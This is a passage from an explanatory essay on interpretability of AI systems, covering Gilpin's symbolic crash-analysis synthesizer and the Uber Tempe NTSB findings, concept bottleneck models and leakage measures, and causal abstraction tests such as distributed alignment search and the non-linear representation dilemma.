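The recommendation to avoid the object conflicts with the recommendation to proceed, so the synthesizer tests the goal tree. The object is moving, near and large, which makes it a threat. The condition "No threatening objects" fails, so passenger safety can't be established. The synthesizer stores the new fact that the object is a threat and uses it as the reason to follow the lidar's recommendation. Its final explanation recommends swerving and slowing down, because the car is going too fast to stop suddenly and the lidar data provide a strong reason to avoid the object.

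The synthesizer discounts the vision system but still uses its output as evidence that something is there, because the labels all indicate an object even though they conflict about what it is. This is a sensible way to use unreliable output, and it is probably the best idea in the architecture.

### What the investigators found

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its final report the year before Gilpin finished the thesis. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a more detailed timeline:

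| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's lane |
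| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The first label came from radar, and the timeline lists lidar as the source of all the others, which kept changing. So Gilpin's division between an unreliable vision system and a dependable lidar doesn't match the real car.

The label changes were so harmful because the software stopped using an object's earlier positions each time its label changed. It therefore had no record of the woman moving steadily across the road, and it treated her as static or predicted that she would travel along a lane like a vehicle or bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

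This matters because Gilpin's definition of a threat requires the object to be moving. If the synthesizer had relied on the real software's predictions, it would have found a static object at several of these moments, and the goal "no threatening objects" would have held. The simulated lidar gave the right answer because it kept track of the movement that the real software had discarded, and a symbolic layer can't recover information discarded by the layer beneath it.

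Uber later updated the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, which applies Gilpin's idea of doubting the label but keeping the detection. It also added crossing outside a crosswalk to the pedestrian actions the software could predict. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. That version included several changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much each one contributed.

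For its warning to have an effect, the synthesizer would also have needed some control over the brakes. When Uber's system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to take over. The NTSB reports that Uber included this delay because it was worried about false alarms. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay left only 0.2 seconds.

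An earlier warning would have made a sudden stop unnecessary. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 m) from the collision point and travelling at about 45 mph. Even within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the system could brake, the car could have stopped in about 42 m. The output of Gilpin's synthesizer was that the car was going too fast to stop suddenly, but the labels "fast" and "near" aren't enough to determine whether there is room to stop. The designer has to choose a distance for "near", and if it were 30 m, the warning would come too late for the car to stop.

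Gilpin calls failed communication between subsystems the root cause of the crash. The NTSB instead named as the probable cause the operator's looking at a phone when the job was to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Gilpin's diagnosis could apply only to the software's part in the crash, and even there the main fault seems to have been how the software tracked one object.

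### Errors inserted on purpose

Gilpin also tested the architecture on nuScenes, a collection of recordings from cars driving in Boston and Singapore. People had labelled the objects in them and drawn boxes around each one. The published labels were meant to be free of errors, so Gilpin added errors to them.

In each frame, a random process altered about half of the objects, either replacing an object's label or changing its size by up to two standard deviations. In one example, an adult 1.64 m tall was relabelled as a "traffic cone", and the monitor flagged the object as too tall for a cone. The test covered 18,538 labelled objects, and the results are averages over ten runs.

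| Method | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer: report every error that any monitor finds | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always prefer one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Use the passenger-safety goal | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

A false positive is a correct object that the system flags as wrong, and a false negative is an error that it misses. Always preferring one subsystem cut false negatives by more than half but slightly increased false positives. Using the safety goal reduced both. This is reasonable evidence that the goal helps, because the comparison changes only how the synthesizer settles conflicts.

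The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. The percentages in each row add up to 100, so they are shares of all the objects. If half the objects were mislabeled, false positives of 4.8% mean that the system wrongly flagged almost one in ten of the correctly labeled objects. If the same rates held on a road where only one label in a hundred was wrong, then out of 10,000 objects the system would catch about 97 of the 100 errors and raise about 950 false alarms. About nine out of ten warnings would be mistaken, and Uber's engineers had delayed the brakes because of false alarms.

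How hard the test was also depended on the size of the inserted errors. Gilpin notes that both kinds of mistake would fall towards zero with much larger changes in size. Real errors could be harder to catch than inserted ones. When a random process relabels a person as a traffic cone, the box stays person-sized, so the label contradicts the size. A network that mistakes a person for a cone may also draw a cone-sized box, and the monitor would then find no contradiction. Gilpin looked for existing networks whose real mistakes could serve as a test, but found none trained for the nuScenes tasks.

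Each inserted error also lasted only one frame. Gilpin left out errors that last several frames because creating them would have required careful tracking of objects. The Tempe software's changing labels were an error that lasted several frames.

### What the symbolic layers leave out

Gilpin set the priorities by hand and acknowledges this as a limitation. The experiments used only the passenger safety goal, so they didn't test the ranking, and we don't know how the synthesizer would handle a conflict between, for example, comfort and efficiency. The top goal is also open to question because it covers only the passenger, whereas in Tempe it was a pedestrian who died and the person in the car was unhurt. The goal protects a pedestrian only if she counts as a threat to the car. Anyone reading the tree can see this and object to it, which is an advantage over a network that has learned its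 priorities from data.

One chapter of the thesis describes an attempt to have the system learn new rules. A small robot car drove past coloured cones standing in for traffic lights. If the car recorded an unexpected sequence only once, the program treated the sequence as an exception. If the sequence occurred repeatedly, such as red straight after green, the program added a rule accepting it. This worked as intended on all 15 test sequences.

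However, such a rule rests only on how often the car recorded the sequence. A trace can show that number, but no principle explains why the sequence is acceptable. To filter out dangerous lessons, the program scored how negative the wording of each explanation was, but it gave "I saw a car run a red light" the same neutral score as "I saw a green light". Gilpin points out that a car which often saw ambulances going through red lights should not conclude that it may do so too. It would need to know why ambulances are an exception.

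The monitor also doesn't explain the vision system's labels. It can reject "a mailbox crossing the street", but it can't identify what in the image led the network to that label. It can't catch plausible mistakes either. If a network labels a child at the kerb as a fire hydrant, and gives the hydrant a suitable size, nothing in the description conflicts with common sense. Gilpin recognises the same problem in automatic image captions, which often describe a reasonable scene that isn't the one in the picture. As future work, she proposes extending the monitors to the networks' internal representations.

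### Letting the symbolic layer decide

Gilpin's synthesizer analysed logs of the simulated crash and never controlled the car. Its explanation of why the object was a threat faithfully describes the synthesizer's own reasoning, but doesn't explain why a car's driving software behaved as it did. The physics in Cross's planner is similar in this respect.

In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose having a symbolic program make the decisions. The program, called an agent, holds beliefs about its surroundings as logical statements and chooses among plans that people have written in advance. The system uses machine learning only for narrow tasks such as classifying images. The agent and a component that builds explanations receive all the information in the system, so the beliefs and rules that led to a decision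 are on record.

One example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to C instead. An operator who asks why can learn that the sensors indicated an obstacle between A and B and that the rover is not supposed to collide with obstacles. The second reason is a principle that the rover used to choose its plan, so the explanation is both faithful and a justification.

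The operator could also ask why the rover *can't* go to waypoint X. The agent would test the instruction without moving and find that X is closer to a storage drum than its rules allow. An inspector could use such questions to test the safety rules before anyone put the rover in the building. By contrast, Gilpin's test of the simulated crash could begin only once there was a log to analyse.

The main drawback is inflexibility, because people have to foresee the situations and write the plans. That is more practical in a waste store with fixed waypoints than on a city street. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the design they describe, so there are no results to compare with Gilpin's.

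Another advantage of their design is that existing tools can exhaustively check the decision-making code of some agents. A tool might prove that the rover never chooses a waypoint that it *believes* is too close to a drum, but the proof wouldn't show whether the belief is true. If the image classifier mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the rover will make a correct decision from a false belief and explain it faithfully. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that the rover could show the operator a picture of the obstacle along with the explanation. The operator could then see that it was only a shadow, but not why the classifier made the mistake.

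## Concept bottleneck models: a learned layer with human names

The rover's operator could see that the image classifier had mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, but not why. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network designed to show part of the reason. It first predicts named properties, called concepts, from an image, then works out its answer from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea and showed that it could compete with ordinary networks.

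One concept bottleneck model graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-point scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. These concepts form a layer of qualitative values, like "high" and "rising" for the tank. The tank's designer chose the threshold for "high", but here people supply the concept names and labelled examples, and the network learns to predict the concepts from pixels.

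### Two functions and a joint loss

The first function, *g*, turns an image *x* into concept predictions *ĉ*. The second, *f*, turns those predictions into an answer *ŷ*:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*),  *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*).

To build such a model, an engineer resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and trains each unit to match its concept. The aim is a network layer that is also a knowledge layer.

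Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. If *y* is the true answer and *c*ⱼ is the true value of concept *j*, the joint loss for one image is

*L*_answer(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + *λ* Σⱼ *L*_concept(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ).

*λ* sets how much weight the concept losses get. Suppose the answer loss is 0.30 and the concept losses add up to 0.50. The total is 0.80 when *λ* is 1 but only 0.305 when *λ* is 0.01, so at the lower setting, getting the concepts right barely reduces the total. When *λ* is 0, the model is an ordinary network.

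An engineer can also train the two functions independently, *g* on images and *f* on the true concept labels, and join them afterwards. Because *f* is not trained on *g*'s predictions, it doesn't learn to adjust for the errors *g* tends to make.

On the X-rays, the joint model's typical error was 0.418 of a grade, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. It misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network and 24.0% for the independently trained model.

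### Correcting a concept

An intervention changes one internal value of a system to see how its output changes. Researchers can intervene on unnamed values too, but the values in a concept bottleneck layer have names, so a person can tell what they should be.

Suppose the second stage computes the arthritis grade as 2 × (bone spur) + 1 × (narrowed joint space). The first stage outputs 0.9 for the spur and 0.2 for the narrowing, so the grade is 2.0. A radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.2.

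Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concept values with those radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. One can also try to read the concepts from the internal values of an ordinary network, but this was less accurate and gives no clear way to change one concept without disturbing others.

One X-ray model, trained with *λ* at 0.01, got slightly worse when its concept values were corrected. Its second stage evidently relied on information in those values beyond the concepts themselves.

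### Two birds with red wings

If two equally common species, A and B, both have red wings, the true value of "red wings" is 1 for both and can't distinguish them. But the network might output 0.91 for every bird of species A and 0.97 for every bird of species B. Both values round to 1, so a test of concept accuracy would count them as correct. The second stage could then learn to answer "B" above 0.94 and "A" below it, and would identify every bird correctly.

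This is leakage, meaning that a value that is supposed to represent one named concept carries extra information. The displayed reason is "red wings" in both cases, though red wings can't distinguish A from B. If a birdwatcher confirms that a bird of species A has red wings and sets the value to 1, the model's answer changes from "A", which was correct, to "B".

This behaviour reduces the total training loss, even when *λ* is 1. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering the output for species A from 0.97 to 0.91 adds about 0.06 to the concept loss. Guessing between two species gives a loss of 0.69, and reading the difference between the two outputs reduces that almost to zero.

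### "Concept 1 or concept 2"

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) produced leakage in a task with only two concepts. Each input was a list of seven numbers, and the right answer was "yes" if concept 1 or concept 2 was true. They compared one hard model with two soft ones. The hard model rounded each concept to 0 or 1, and its stages were trained independently. The soft models passed on probabilities, and their stages were trained jointly, with *λ* at 1 in one model and 0.01 in the other.

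The value for concept 1 should depend only on concept 1. In the hard model it did, except on some inputs where its prediction was uncertain. In the soft model with *λ* at 1, the value also varied with concept 2 and with the answer, although concept accuracy was essentially the same as the hard model's. With *λ* at 0.01, the value labelled "concept 1" followed the answer more closely than it followed concept 1. When the researchers replaced predicted concept values with the true ones, the hard model's accuracy rose with each correction, and the leakier models did worse.

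In their tests on pictures of simple solid objects, two soft models, with *λ* at 0.1 and 0.01, scored 100% on both the concepts and the answers. Replacing every predicted concept with its true value left the first model's accuracy on the answers unchanged but cut the second's to about 33%. Neither model had predicted any concept wrongly, so the replacement only changed values such as 0.97 to 1.

### Measuring leakage

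Concept accuracy misses all this, so researchers turned to information theory. The entropy *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, and the mutual information *I*(*c*; *y*) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows *c*. Parisini and colleagues define the concepts-task leakage of concept *j* as

CTLⱼ = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ⱼ; *y*) − *I*(*c*ⱼ; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

For the two birds, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The true concept removes none of it and the predicted value removes all of it, so the score is 1, the maximum. A second score, interconcept leakage, is based on a similar comparison between pairs of concepts. Across eight datasets, models with more concepts-task leakage tended to lose more accuracy when the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones.

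Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, ask instead what the predictions add for someone who already knows all the true concepts:

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*).

This measure also gives 1 bit for the birds. The estimate comes from training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then comparing their uncertainty. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity, but the measure generally followed the amount of leakage built into artificial data.

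The two measures can disagree when the answer to predict is "concept 1 or concept 2". Suppose each concept is true half the time, independently of the other. The two concepts together determine the answer, so Makonnen's measure is zero whatever the model does. But if the value labelled "concept 1" actually encodes the answer, its concepts-task leakage is about 0.62. Parisini's measure therefore also detects information stored under the wrong name, which is enough to spoil an explanation, while Makonnen's detects only information from outside the concept list.

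The papers also differ on hard concepts. Parisini and colleagues treat their hard models as free of leakage, while Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which hard concepts leaked, though less than soft ones. Independent training probably explains much of the difference, because a second stage trained only on true concepts cannot learn what the first stage's mistakes reveal about the answer.

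A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.0017 for a variant called ECBM. ECBM's score is so low because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. Like the timer's "level high and rising" display, its concepts can be accurate and still play no part in the decision.

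### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the models' design. The concept loss requires the value to contain enough information to work out the concept, but nothing prevents the value from also containing other information. In the worst case, a single value could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

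Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a third term to the loss, which requires the value to be predictable from the concept as well. For a yes-or-no concept, this term pulls the value towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Random noise blurs small differences around those targets. The values for both red-winged species would move towards 3, and the second stage could no longer rely on a small gap between them. Formally, the term reduces *I*(*Z*ⱼ; *X* | *C*ⱼ), the information that value *j* carries about the image beyond its concept.

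The remedy also defines which value to enter when correcting a concept. To mark a concept as present in some of the standard bird models, Koh and colleagues had to choose a value for that concept's unit, and they used the 95th percentile of the unit's outputs in training. In the minimal model, the value for "present" is 3 by design.

The table compares standard models with minimal models at the strictest setting. "Extra information" is the share of uncertainty about relevant but unlisted properties that the internal values remove, beyond what the concepts explain.

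| Task | Standard: accuracy | Standard: extra information | Minimal: accuracy | Minimal: extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a solid object | 100.0% | 18.1% | 30.1% | 0.0% |
| Bird species | 77.6% | 3.8% | 73.5% | 2.4% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 73.8% | 18.5% | 70.5% | 17.6% |

The shape task is the clearest case I can think of where a named layer fails to support the answer. The model had to choose among four shapes, using a layer whose named concepts covered only the object's colour and size. The standard model named the shape correctly every time. Without leakage, accuracy fell to 30.1%, when guessing would give about 25%.

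The remedy worked less well on everyday photographs, where almost all the extra information remained. The strength of the penalty also matters. With the weakest penalty, the minimal model kept little information about the unlisted floor and wall colours (2.5%), yet it still named every shape. Colour and size can't identify a shape, so the model's values must still have encoded shape, which this measure doesn't cover.

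### In defence of leakage

A model that drops from 100% to 30% represents its concepts faithfully but is useless for the task. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this is usually the case, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If the list for an animal classifier leaves out scales, the remaining concepts may not be enough to identify a reptile. Lists are incomplete because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a later task will need.

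Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may encode information about spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then alters that information too. Parisini and colleagues conclude that such a model may be unsafe. Espinosa Zarlenga would keep the extra information but store it where corrections don't affect it.

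Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* means the extra part of the representation holds all the information about the answer that the listed concepts miss. *Localisation* means the useful information about each concept is in the part that a correction changes. The training loss encourages both by including the answer loss computed with every listed concept set to its true value.

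The main test was bird identification with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model's second stage received 500 unnamed values as well as the named concepts. This model identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for an independently trained model with the 22 concepts alone. It predicted the concepts about as well as that model did, and correcting its predictions improved its answers. A similar model trained without the extra loss term barely responded to corrections. The result refutes the general claim that leakage ruins interventions.

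The evidence that such a model also *reasons* like a leak-free one is weaker. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the second stage of each model. On average, the leaky and leak-free models shared 4.31 of the five, nearly as many as two leak-free models shared (4.45). But many small weights can together contribute more to a score than a few large ones. If the values lie between 0 and 1, five weights of 2 can contribute at most 10, while 500 weights of 0.1 can contribute 50. The unnamed values must have mattered, because the leaky model with only some of its concepts corrected outperformed the leak-free model with all 22 corrected.

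Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model with the same list explains no more and is less accurate. That is a good reason to prefer the leaky model for identifying birds. For justification, the leak-free model has the advantage that when it is wrong, the fault lies in a named concept, the weights or the list. A user of the leaky model who sees "red wings, hooked beak" can't tell whether those concepts or the 500 other values determined the answer.

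### Correcting only some of the concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term covers the case in which somebody has corrected every concept, but a busy radiologist or birdwatcher will check only two or three. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when only some concepts are corrected. Its authors come from both sides of the dispute and include Espinosa Zarlenga and one of Parisini's co-authors.

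It begins with a proof that sufficiency and localisation don't guarantee safe corrections. In a version with simple numbers, the true answer is *C* + 10*U*, where *C* is a listed concept, *U* is an unlisted factor, and each is 0 or 1. The model's one unnamed value is 0 if its prediction of *C* equals *U*, and 1 if they differ. The second stage recovers *U* by combining the two. Suppose *C* is really 1 and *U* is 0, but the model predicts that *C* is 0:

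| | Value for *C* | Unnamed value | Recovered *U* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Before the correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

Before the correction, the answer is wrong by 1. Afterwards it is wrong by 10, because the unnamed value made sense only alongside the mistaken prediction. Localisation holds exactly in this example, and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely if the model gets *C* wrong rarely enough. The harm has no upper limit, because any larger number could replace 10.

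Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that the two conditions alone can't guarantee good corrections, since the second stage also has to respond properly. The proof shows how badly the second stage can respond, but not how often trained models behave this way.

For that, Verghese and colleagues trained models on birds with 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, correcting all 50 helped on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss at some point along the way was higher than with no corrections at all. They then added a term that penalises any rise in the loss when one more concept is corrected:

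*L*_mono = average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it).

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The 91.2% figure overstates the problem because it counts any rise in loss, however small. The largest rise averaged 0.0054 before the new term was added and 0.0004 after. In models with neither term, correcting every concept raised the loss by 0.0198. Harm was greater when the concept list left out more of what mattered for the answer.

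This harm is an average over many photographs. A person correcting one X-ray needs to know whether that particular correction will help, and neither loss term guarantees that it will.

### From the concepts to the answer

A successful correction shows that a concept affects the answer, but not that it is a good reason for the answer. Koh and colleagues point out that a model could use swelling to predict severe arthritis even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis. The second stage learns which concepts go with which answers, and it would learn an accidental association as readily as a causal one.

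The reasoning can even run backwards, from species to concept. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, a crow whose wings are hidden is still labelled "black wings". The network can get that concept right only by recognising the crow from something else. The display then presents the black wings as a reason for "crow", even though the network inferred them from signs that the bird was a crow. The researchers avoided correcting concepts that weren't visible in the photograph, but training on these labels still rewards the shortcut.

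The knee X-rays are a better case, because radiologists use bone spurs and joint narrowing to assign the grade. If the concept values are free of leakage, "there are bone spurs and the joint space is narrow" justifies a high grade. The grading standard connects these findings to the grade, much as a definition of maintainability supported the Lisp adviser's suggestions, but the network doesn't contain the standard, so a radiologist has to supply it. Justifying a treatment recommendation would take more than a standard, because somebody would have to explain why a drug suits tumours of a certain grade. The weights record only that the drug and the grade went together in past cases.

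## A small network with a known two-step solution: testing whether a layer is really there

The engineer who builds a concept bottleneck model decides which unit stands for which concept, though leakage can still add information that the concept's name doesn't cover. In an ordinary network nobody has assigned concepts to units, so researchers first have to find out whether it contains any concepts. They have practised on a task with obvious intermediate steps.

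The input is four objects, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The answer is true if "*a* equals *b*" and "*c* equals *d*" are both true or both false. So (3, 3, 5, 5) and (3, 4, 5, 7) give true, and (3, 3, 5, 7) gives false. Psychologists call this task hierarchical equality and use it to test whether someone can compare relations as well as objects.

A person would work out whether *a* equals *b* and whether *c* equals *d*, then compare the two results. These two facts form a small knowledge layer between the data and the answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained networks with three layers of units on the task. In the smallest network, each layer had 16 units and each object was a random list of four numbers. The networks answered perfectly, even for objects not in the training data.

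Perfect accuracy doesn't show that a network uses the two facts, because other procedures also get every answer right. One works out only whether *a* equals *b* and leaves the rest to a single final step. Another just carries *a* forward and does all the comparing at the end.

### Swapping one fact

Causal abstraction is a standard for deciding whether a network carries out a given procedure. It treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for how each variable gets its value from others. The procedure is an abstraction of the network if there is a translation from the network's states to the procedure's states under which matching changes have matching effects. If *L* is the network, *H* the procedure, *x* an input, *i* a change to the network's internal values and *τ* the translation, then

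*τ*(*L*ᵢ(*x*)) = *H*_τ(i)(*τ*(*x*)).

Making the change and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the matching change.

The usual change is an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run into another. In the two-step procedure it works like this:

1. Run the base input, (3, 3, 5, 7). The first fact is true, the second is false, and the answer is false.
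2. Run the source input, (1, 4, 6, 6). The first fact is false, the second is true, and the answer is again false.
3. Go back to the base run and replace its first fact with the one from the source. Both facts are now false, so the answer is true.

The researcher then does the same to the network, copying the units that might hold the first fact from the source run into the base run and letting the later layers finish. If those units hold the first fact, the network should answer true, as the two-step account predicts. That answer would otherwise be surprising, because copying every unit would reproduce the source's answer of false, and copying irrelevant units would leave the base's answer, which is also false.

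One swap isn't enough to show that the units hold the first fact. If they held *a* instead, the same swap would turn the base input into (1, 3, 5, 7), for which the answer is also true. A second swap, with (1, 1, 6, 7) as the source, can distinguish the two accounts. The source's first fact is true, like the base's, so the two-step account predicts that the answer will stay false. Copying *a* would again give (1, 3, 5, 7) and change the answer to true.

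Researchers therefore test many pairs and compute the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer) ÷ (all swaps tested).

If 850 of 1,000 swaps match, the score is 85%. A score of about 50% is no better than guessing.

### A fact spread over several units

To run the test, one has to know which units to copy. Trying one group after another is slow, and it assumes that each fact has units of its own. Geiger and colleagues show what can go wrong with a tiny network that computes "*p* and *q*", where each input is 0 or 1. It has two units,

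*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*  and  *h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*,

and it answers true if they add up to more than 1.8. That happens only when *p* and *q* are both 1, for a total of 1.88.

Suppose the base input has *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, and the source input has both equal to 1. Replacing the base's *p* with the source's should make the answer true. Copying *h*₁ from the source gives a total of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which leaves the answer false, because *h*₁ mixes *p* with *q*. The two units are *p* and *q* rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back, changing *p* to 1 and rotating forward again gives a total of 1.88, and the answer becomes true.

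Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. It rotates the values in one network layer for both the base and source runs, copies some of the rotated values from the source to the base, rotates back, and lets the network finish the base run. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the answers closer to the predicted ones, and repeats this over many pairs. The network's weights stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to learn how many rotated values a variable needs, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to a Llama language model. Large networks need a method like this because they store more features than they have units, which is called superposition.

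For the equality network with 16 units per layer, using eight rotated values for each variable, the scores were:

| Procedure | Network layer 1 | Network layer 2 | Network layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out both facts | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Works out only whether *a* equals *b* | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Carries *a* forward | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Without rotation, the best score for both facts was 73%. The two facts therefore seem to be present in the first network layer, spread over many units, and to no longer exist as separate values by the third. These scores are the best of three runs, and Geiger and colleagues measured them on the same data they had used to fit the rotation, so the scores may be slightly too high.

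A value can score perfectly without representing what researchers think it does. In the same paper, the researchers studied BERT, an older language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The model had to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. The researchers looked for a variable recording whether the first word implies the second, and in the ninth layer it scored 100%. But a second rotation split that variable into the two words, scoring up to 98%, so the layer held both words and the model had not yet compared them. When the researchers tried to extract *a* from the equality network's value for "*a* equals *b*", they scored only 51%, so that value does seem to represent the relation.

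### The non-linear representation dilemma

Rotation is restrictive because it can only produce weighted sums of the units, and a network might store a fact in some other way. But allowing any reversible mapping between the network's values and the procedure's variables makes the test too easy to pass.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) show why with an example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Suppose the four objects are 0s and 1s. A circuit works out whether *a* equals *b*, then works out the final answer directly from all four objects, without separately comparing *c* with *d*. However, we can define a variable that is true when the first result matches the final answer. For every input, this variable is true if *c* equals *d* and false if not. For (1, 1, 0, 1), the first result is true and the final answer is false, so the variable is false, which is correct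 because *c* and *d* differ.

With this relabelling, the circuit passes the swap test for the two-step procedure. But to make the first fact false while the invented second fact stays false, the researcher has to set the final answer to true, which is the answer the test was supposed to predict. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions doesn't show where the lower-level system represents each variable.

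Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a suitable mapping exists for any network and any procedure that meet five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different values in every network layer, so no information about the input disappears.
3. In every layer, some setting of the values leads to each possible answer.
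4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to accommodate the procedure's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain how the mapping can do the reasoning that the researcher attributes to the network. Under the second, each input leaves its own pattern, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from its pattern and compute the facts itself. Under the third, each answer has a setting that produces it, so the mapping can turn a swapped fact into a setting that makes the network give the predicted answer.

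The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, so the researchers also tried to learn one, using a reversible neural network instead of a rotation. On the equality task, rotations again did worse in the third layer, but the reversible network scored nearly 100% in all three layers. It also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. In a similar check in 2023, Geiger and colleagues found that rotations failed on random networks unless the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

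The second task used Pythia, a family of open language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed procedure works out the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to pick a name. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the flexible mapping matched the procedure to all four sizes. It also scored 100% on models with random weights. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network can do the task.

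Neither rotations nor the flexible mapping found the procedure that carries *a* forward, probably because the mapping was too small. The score on the language task was also low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

A researcher who allows only rotations may miss facts that a network stores in some other way, but if any mapping is allowed, the mapping itself may supply the facts the researcher finds. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide which mappings to allow. They were inclined to trust linear mappings for the name task, because the linear scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy during training, but they admitted that they couldn't turn this intuition into an argument.

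### Asking for predictions

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, had already raised a version of this problem. They argued that if any mapping will do, it is trivial to say that a physical object carries out a computation. In their 2025 reply to Sutter's theorem, Geiger and colleagues largely accept it. On their minimal definition, a network implements every procedure for which a mapping exists, since a researcher can use the mapping to control the network. But they hold that some claims that a network implements a procedure explain nothing.

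They judge an explanation by whether it predicts what happens in new cases. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If she does so by comparing two relations, she should also manage shapes and arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, the two-step account described her success too broadly. By this standard, the mapping that failed on unfamiliar names explained very little. They also cite work in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

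This is a good reason to test on new kinds of input, but new inputs won't expose the circuit's invented second fact, because it is right for every input. Geiger and colleagues also want explanations to predict how a system will behave after further learning. That is more promising here, because a circuit that has never compared *c* with *d* separately may not learn a new task about them as easily as one that has.

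### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear mappings can also find variables that a network doesn't use. Restricting the mapping to linear functions, a simpler reply that looked safe for a year, therefore doesn't rule out such variables.

Their example is the absurd grammar rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. No competent language model follows this rule. But a model may well represent the subject's gender, which it needs to choose "he" or "she", and it has some value that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

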